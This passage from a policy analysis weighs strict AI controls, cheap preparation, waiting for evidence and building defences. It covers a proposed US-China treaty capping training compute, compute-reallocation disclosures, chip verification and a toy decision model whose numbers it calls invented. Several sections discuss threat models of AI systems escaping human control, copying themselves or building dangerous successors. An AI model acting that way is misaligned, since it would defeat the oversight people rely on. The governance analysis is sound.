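The most ambitious proposal is meant to stop both the spread of chips and the improvement of methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), including Barnett, drafted a full treaty that the United States and China would lead, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They believe that AI far more capable than humans would probably escape human control and could cause human extinction, so they want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

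The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than DeepSeek-V3 took. It would also ban using more than 10²³ FLOP to train existing models further, because many such models are already public. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using existing AI systems.

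To enforce these limits, countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities and register its chips. They would update the register every 90 days and announce transfers 14 days ahead. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. On the paper's assumptions, a cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, and production would stop at any factory whose output they couldn't track.

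These limits would soon become inadequate if training methods kept improving. If g is 3, the figure Scher and colleagues use, then two and a half years from now a single H100 could do what 16 can do today. If g is 10, that would happen in about 14 months. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider possibly infeasible and certainly undesirable. A sudden discovery could be worse because it would come without warning. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs 7.2-fold, which equals nearly two years of progress at g = 3.

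The treaty would therefore restrict research into better general-purpose training methods, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips. A compute cap wouldn't be enough, partly because the treaty allows unmonitored clusters of 16 H100s, and researchers could have developed about half of the innovations in Barnett's 2025 study with eight H100s.

Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work, placing auditors in some organisations and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Barnett notes that a government would struggle to recruit many of these people for a secret programme without anyone noticing.

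### Objections to the agreement

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". The treaty would permit work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, but the boundary would be hard to draw because a better training method can improve both medical and general models. The treaty would also make it illegal to publish or teach prohibited methods. They compare this to the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen produces it. American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional.

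The treaty would also delay benefits. IFP warns that slowing frontier AI development could slow economic growth and delay cures for diseases. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would give up useful capabilities, though they would allow exceptions for areas such as medical technology and self-driving cars. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the loss. Someone who considers that risk very small, or thinks AI companies can manage it as they go, has little reason to accept such a broad halt.

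Verification would be difficult too. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to find sites with 10,000 or more chips fairly easily, but they aren't sure about sites with 1,000. They think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find, and their limit is 16 chips. Scher and Thiergart found that most verification methods need years of development. One of the more promising methods would put chips in small groups, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions but couldn't efficiently train a large model together.

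AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) replies that the United States and China wouldn't have to wait for new technology if they gave auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. That could work well for known companies, but it wouldn't reveal a secret government laboratory. Barnett points out that states may refuse to let inspectors into classified research programmes, just as they may with military data centres. Monitoring a few thousand human researchers will also reveal much less if AI systems can do the research themselves.

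The treaty might also give governments too much power. A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would oversee the training limits and the boundaries of legal research, and either country could veto changes. Governments could also use the system to track researchers for other reasons. Scher and colleagues respond that the current path is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of it. Their reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but weak if the treaty mainly prevents gradual improvements that many competing companies would otherwise share.

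### Moving compute away from capabilities research

Interest in a milder slowdown grew in July 2026, when over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI development. IFP, which supports preparing for this but doesn't call for a slowdown now, suggests shifting resources from the riskiest research towards safety work and wider use of existing AI.

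*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could show that it had made such a shift. The company would first log all its computing work in a database, recording who ran each job, on which chips and for how long. The logs would also identify the code and data used in research jobs, and the model used in each job that served users.

The company would then convert its chips into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, estimate how much compute was idle, and sort the rest by purpose. Work would count as capabilities research if it made models more capable in any way, even if it also made them safer. This would include training stronger models, generating data for them, testing new algorithms, and running AI systems that help with any of these.

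About every two weeks, the company would publish the share of compute that went to each purpose, its methods, and an estimate of the error. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classified as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would check the report. Dean and Larsen would first put these disclosures in the safety frameworks that California already requires, and later move them to a channel with stronger penalties for false statements, such as financial reports.

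In their example, a company that isn't slowing down spends 66% of its compute on capabilities and about 19% on serving customers. After the shift, it spends 20% on capabilities and 51% on serving customers. The company could earn more from its existing models while developing new ones more slowly, which partly answers the objection about delayed benefits. Unlike the treaty, the proposal wouldn't require officials to decide which ideas researchers may pursue.

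How much this would slow research depends on σ. Cutting capabilities compute to less than a third could slow researchers considerably if they can't make up for the missing compute, but the effect would be much smaller if automated researchers can easily compensate. Developers outside the scheme could keep reproducing older capabilities, though they would have fewer new methods to copy from the leaders.

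A fixed share also becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips. If a company's total compute grows 3.3-fold in a year, 20% of the new total equals 66% of the old one. The shift in the example would therefore set capabilities compute back by about a year. To stop capabilities compute from growing again, the permitted share would have to keep falling.

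## Should governments act before the leverage shrinks?

Most of these measures impose burdens now, and nobody knows yet whether governments will need them. Early action makes sense if it would preserve a lot of leverage and if the danger is large enough to justify controls that may prove unnecessary. Preparation that imposes few burdens is easier to justify than strict controls. But it can't stop efficiency gains, and it is useful only if governments notice the danger in time and are willing to act.

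### What governments could lose

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided that it posed unacceptable risks. He sorts 15 developments that might stop them from doing so into four groups and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
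|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | – | Governments lose track of existing chips or can't track new ones | Chip owners defeat monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training compute | Developers train across many small sites; research restrictions fail | – |
| Dangerous models | A developer trains one, releases one, or releases one that can run and copy itself without human help | – | – |
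| Politics | – | Society comes to depend on AI; power spreads to more countries | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |

The ratings are Barnett's judgements, but most are easy to understand. A government could in principle find and collect chips, but it can't make researchers forget a better training method. Trained models are also hard to eliminate. Developers routinely keep many copies of a model's weights during training, so even an honest company couldn't prove to a rival state that it had deleted them all.

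Lost control over algorithms is harder to recover than lost control over chips, but governments may still gain more from acting early on chips, because the spread of chips is much easier to slow. Only restrictions on research would do much to slow algorithmic progress, and few governments would accept those today.

Barnett also argues that no clear signal will mark the point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Before training a model, developers can't be sure what it will be able to do, and there is no reliable test for whether a model could start building dangerous successors. He concludes that governments should act before the evidence is clear.

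Waiting could make some kinds of control politically easier, however, even as technical leverage shrinks. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today but might if they came to fear a race to catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But waiting could also make control politically harder, because investors are already spending heavily in the expectation of further progress, and a society that relies on AI every day may resist limits on it.

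### Irreversible decisions and irreversible harm

Economists have studied similar choices. *Metis AI* (2026) describes a 1974 result by Arrow and Fisher, who found that when a decision is permanent and its consequences are uncertain, keeping the option to choose differently later has value. A company that builds a factory can't get all its money back if demand disappoints, so it may do better to wait even if the factory looks profitable. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies this reasoning to companies deciding when to adopt AI.

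The same reasoning can favour early action when delay causes permanent harm. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives an example from climate policy. Waiting can be best if researchers learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but cutting emissions early is better if they learn slowly and the climate may soon pass a tipping point.

Acting early and waiting can both have effects that are hard to reverse. Laws are hard to repeal once agencies and companies have organised around them, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Whether to act now therefore depends on how much governments would learn by waiting and how much control they would lose.

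### A small decision model

A simple model can make this trade-off clearer. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose there is a probability p that strict controls on AI will prove necessary. If they do, the world faces a loss L, and controls prevent a share e of it. That share is e₀ if the government acts now and falls to e₁ if it waits. Controls cost c, including any benefits of AI that people have to give up. A government that waits learns whether controls are necessary, and pays for them only if they are. The expected costs are

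Act now: c + p(1 − e₀)L

Wait: p[c + (1 − e₁)L]

Acting now is cheaper if

pL(e₀ − e₁) > c(1 − p)

The left side is the extra harm the government can expect if it waits. The right side is what it can expect to save by not paying for unnecessary controls.

Let p = 0.1, c = 1, e₀ = 0.8 and e₁ = 0.4. If the loss L is 100 times the cost of controls, the left side is 4 and the right side is 0.9, so the government should act now. If L is only 10 times the cost, the left side is 0.4 and waiting is better. The two choices are equally good at L = 22.5. People who agree on how fast leverage is shrinking can therefore still disagree about whether to act now. With L = 100, acting now is better if p is above about 2.4%, but with L = 10, p must be above 20%.

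A government can also prepare. Suppose it pays a small amount k now to keep e at e₀, and imposes strict controls later only if they prove necessary. The expected cost is

Prepare: k + p[c + (1 − e₀)L]

This has a lower expected cost than strict controls now if k is below c(1 − p), which is 0.9 in the example. It has a lower expected cost than waiting if k is below pL(e₀ − e₁), which is 4 for the large loss and 0.4 for the small one. The table shows the expected costs with k = 0.2.

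| Strategy | L = 10 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict controls now | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Wait | 0.7 | 6.1 |
| Prepare, keeping e at 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| Prepare, keeping e at 0.6 | 0.7 | 4.3 |

Preparation is the best choice for both the small and the large loss if it works perfectly, but that is unrealistic. It can help governments keep track of chips, but it can't stop developers from needing fewer of them. In the last row, preparation saves only half of the effectiveness that waiting would lose. Preparation then does no better than waiting if the loss is small, and strict controls now are best if the loss is large.

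A cap on training compute that doesn't restrict research wouldn't stop efficiency gains either. If strict controls now kept e at only 0.6, their expected cost for the large loss would be 5.0, again higher than that of preparation. The case for early action thus depends on how far leverage would otherwise fall and how much of that fall early action would prevent.

The model also assumes that a government that waits will learn the truth in time, which Barnett doubts. Suppose instead that when a warning is needed, it arrives only half the time, and that without it the government does nothing and suffers the whole loss. For L = 100, waiting then has an expected cost of 8.05. Preparation costs 6.25 even if it keeps e at 0.8, while strict controls imposed now still cost 3. For L = 10, waiting and preparing both cost 0.85, still less than the 1.2 for strict controls.

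Without a reliable warning signal, preparation also becomes less attractive, because a government that doesn't notice the danger won't use what it has prepared. This problem affects most of Barnett's recommendations, which involve preparation, and is a strong reason to try to improve the warning.

### What would governments prepare?

Barnett recommends tracking AI capabilities as well as chips. Companies would have to report their models' capabilities, any serious incidents and the hardware they own, and the law would protect employees who report dangers. Governments could also place permanent inspectors inside AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

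His other proposals would help governments act on a warning. Besides tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated, he wants governments to fund ways of telling whether a chip is training a model or only running one. Without such methods, a state that wanted to prove it had stopped training might have to switch off its chips and lose the use of existing AI systems. He also wants the United States and China to start exchanging information about their large data centres, partly to build the trust that later inspections would require.

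Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, make a similar case from a very different political position. They oppose a treaty banning frontier AI development and want to avoid heavy regulation for now. But they think it takes years to hire experts, set up secure testing and write flexible legal powers. If governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, they write, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". They support spending almost any amount of public money on this preparation, as long as it doesn't slow innovation.

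Their main measures are reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protections and government testing of models. These can cost companies very little. For example, the Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. These measures mostly make a timely warning more likely. Barnett's hardware measures do more to preserve control over chips, but they cost more because they would restrict some sales of chips and chipmaking machines.

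Many people who disagree about strict controls could support less burdensome measures, such as documentation and reporting. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is the first kind, and a required nutrition label is the second. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to delay bans, but they think it is a reason to introduce documentation and reporting sooner, since these produce the missing evidence. Their list of 15 such measures includes requiring developers to document how much compute they use, who provides it and where the clusters are.

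New hardware may still come too late for some dangers. Chips that can meter their own use could take up to eight years to become widespread, and by then 16 H100s could probably reproduce a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The same cluster could reproduce a capability that would take 10²⁸ FLOP today in about ten years at g = 3, but in less than five at g = 10. New hardware could therefore help with future dangers if algorithmic progress is fairly slow, while reporting requirements and inspections could help much sooner.

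Preparation is also useful only if a government would act on it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning from business research that a plan to decide later counts as an option only if the decision-maker has a credible right to act, a limited downside and a real choice. A chip register might meet these conditions on paper, but it would help little if companies had become powerful enough to block any restrictions or if voters wouldn't accept them.

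### Why wait for more evidence?

Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024) that governments should wait, and depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". To warn against acting on speculation, he points out that many people considered OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, but companies have since run much stronger models for years "with minimal effects on the threat landscape".

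Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers took a more limited position in a 2024 statement on Stanford RegLab's website. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They also wanted more transparency from developers and more research into risks, so their standard still allows preparation.

California's governor also argued against simply waiting. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" but that its approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed a law that relies mostly on disclosure, which fits the distinction Casper and colleagues draw.

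Casado's example is less convincing for hacking now that Anthropic's Mythos has found thousands of software flaws. Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have legally released a model as capable as Mythos without warning. Evidence about AI systems escaping human control is much harder to interpret, and Casado could reasonably reply that one confirmed danger doesn't justify rules for all the others.

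Requiring observed harm before governments act has a more general problem, because some systems work well until they fail badly. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) therefore also counts evidence from simulations and deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and it argues for using early opportunities to build flexible rules.

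Some calls for more evidence come from people who would profit from delay. Casado's firm invests in AI, and Casper and colleagues found that five signatories of the 2024 statement had not listed their industry ties. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. These conflicts of interest are a good reason to check the evidence carefully, but they don't make the argument for waiting wrong.

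### Objections to early controls

#### Early rules may use the wrong measure

Governments are often bad at predicting how a technology will develop. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which tried to regulate home taping and became mostly obsolete when personal computers spread. SB 1047, with its $100 million minimum training cost, might have become obsolete even faster, because within months DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the base model behind R1.

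Kembery (2024) makes a broader version of this objection in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*. Small models, distributed training and open-weight releases weaken a system built around large, visible clusters. A government that relies on compute controls might therefore neglect other ways of limiting harm, such as better security for model weights and unpublished methods.

Winter and Bullock propose letting an agency update definitions and writing rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs. Both would help, but an agency can also leave an outdated number in place, as the European Commission has done so far. Some early measures avoid this problem because they don't depend on a threshold for dangerous training. For example, a record of who owns advanced chips would be useful whether dangerous training turned out to take 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

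#### Early controls may hasten substitutes

Export controls may have pushed China to make more of its own chips and find more efficient methods, though it is hard to tell how much. Acting early gives rivals more time to adapt, possibly before the controls have prevented anything important.

This objection is much stronger against denying people chips than against recording who has them, because a company that has to report its chips can still use them. Its strength against Barnett's proposal for chips that stop working unless they can prove their location is somewhere in between, since a foreign buyer might prefer a slower chip that nobody else could disable. Even Casado, who opposes most new AI rules, thinks export restrictions on chips have had "limited but likely positive outcomes for the United States".

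#### Early rules may entrench large companies

Casado also worries about regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. Large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and safety staff that a small competitor may not be able to. Maldonado calls needless duties a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

Casper and colleagues reply that leading developers have already promised to do much of what a reporting law would require. That shows that OpenAI or Google can afford the duties, but not whether a new company could. Revenue tests like those in the state laws are a better answer, but they wouldn't stop Barnett's preference for cloud access over chip sales from favouring the largest cloud companies.

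Waiting may not protect competition, though. Barnett expects AI companies to gain economic and political power as their models improve, and to use it to lobby against restraint. A law written in five years could favour the largest companies even more than one written now.

#### Leverage over the frontier may last

Governments that mainly fear the most advanced models may not need to hurry, because they will probably still be able to find the largest data centres in a few years. They could let development continue for now and step in when the leading developers get close to something unacceptable. This objection applies especially to Barnett, who worries most about systems that don't exist yet.

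He answers that control over a training run is useful only before the run ends, because the finished model is so easy to copy and run. Governments would therefore have to recognise the danger in advance and have inspectors and international agreements ready. This is a good reason to prepare early, but not to cap training today if governments can prepare in time.

#### Controls may cost more than they save

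Caution can also cause irreversible harm. Winter and Bullock suggest that excessive regulation of nuclear power kept countries burning dirtier fuels, causing air pollution that killed hundreds of thousands of people. AI controls that delayed medical research might do comparable harm. In the decision model, raising c from 1 to 5 makes waiting slightly better than imposing strict controls now, even for the large loss. Preparation remains much better than either if it keeps e at 0.8.

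Besides costing money, controls could keep expanding, a worry Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan raise in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). To keep a dangerous capability scarce, governments would have to restrict open-weight models, then perhaps paid access to closed ones, and eventually what researchers may publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls to specify where they would stop. Casper and colleagues answer a similar worry about reporting duties by noting that officials would still have to decide on any further restrictions, using the new evidence from the reports. That is reassuring where courts and legislatures work well, but much less so where officials can act alone.

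### Could governments use the time to build defences?

Toner calls the time between the first sign of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She proposes that governments use this temporary advantage to make attacks less damaging, instead of trying to keep the capability scarce indefinitely.

For cyberattacks, governments could help power companies and hospitals improve their security, get the best models into defensive software, and plan for recovery after a major attack. For biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring, and invest in treatments that work against many pathogens. Most of these measures would be useful even if AI never became very dangerous. DNA screening, for example, also helps against attackers who don't use AI.

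Kapoor and Narayanan think the history of cybersecurity supports this approach. Automated tools have long been able to find software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools are freely available, yet they became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have better access to the systems being tested. In the early days of the internet, however, teenagers were able to take down leading shopping sites and search engines before defences improved.

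The time available to prepare may be too short. Open-weight models have recently been about three to seven months behind the best closed ones. That might be long enough to fix a widely used browser, but not to replace old equipment in thousands of hospitals or to develop a new vaccine. Toner proposes starting to prepare when experts can clearly forecast a capability, without waiting for a model to demonstrate it. She thinks experts could already forecast that models would help novices make known pathogens when OpenAI described its Deep Research system as "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

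Compute controls could provide more time. The earlier lag formula implies that cutting followers' compute to a tenth would add 7 to 10 months to their delay. That could more than double the current gap, but only if nobody released or stole the leaders' model weights and followers couldn't make up the difference by distilling the leaders' models. Toner supports limited measures of this kind. Bernardi and colleagues see adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, and Heim and Pilz would prepare tighter limits on compute for capabilities that are inherently hard to defend against.

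In the decision model, waiting becomes better than imposing strict controls now if successful defences cut the potential loss, L, from 100 to 20. However, governments have done little so far to build those defences. Kapoor and Narayanan explain that resilience requires legislators, several agencies and many local organisations to work together, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with a single order. Resilience may be more effective, but a government that can't build it gains nothing from the extra time.

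Toner also accepts that defences could fail. Several new threats might arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes already-downloaded models much better at hacking. She has even less confidence in adaptation if the danger is an AI system that escapes human control. People have long defended themselves against other people with new tools, but never against machines more capable than they are.

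### What would each strategy need?

| Strategy | What has to be true | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Strict controls now | The possible loss is very large, and controls preserve much of the leverage that delay would lose | Efficiency gains weaken the controls anyway, or the controls cost too much |
| Cheap preparation | Governments get a warning in time and are willing to act on it | The warning never comes, or hardware measures arrive too late |
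| Waiting for evidence | Early harms are small enough to recover from, and governments can still respond afterwards | The first clear evidence is a catastrophe or a model nobody can recall |
| Building defences | Defenders can keep up with attackers and have enough time and money | The capability strongly favours attackers, or the AI system itself is the threat |

A fast fall in compute requirements makes waiting riskier, but it also weakens existing controls, so it doesn't clearly favour strict controls over defences. Early controls look better than defences only if governments can also slow the spread of methods and models.

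Much of the disagreement between Barnett and the supporters of resilience is about which danger matters most. Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan mainly discuss people who misuse AI. With misuse, more than one attacker may eventually get the capability, and society can reduce the damage from each attack. Barnett is more concerned about AI systems that could cause a catastrophe on their own or build successors that could. If such a system is possible and defences wouldn't stop it, governments have to prevent the first training run, and a few months' warning afterwards would help little.
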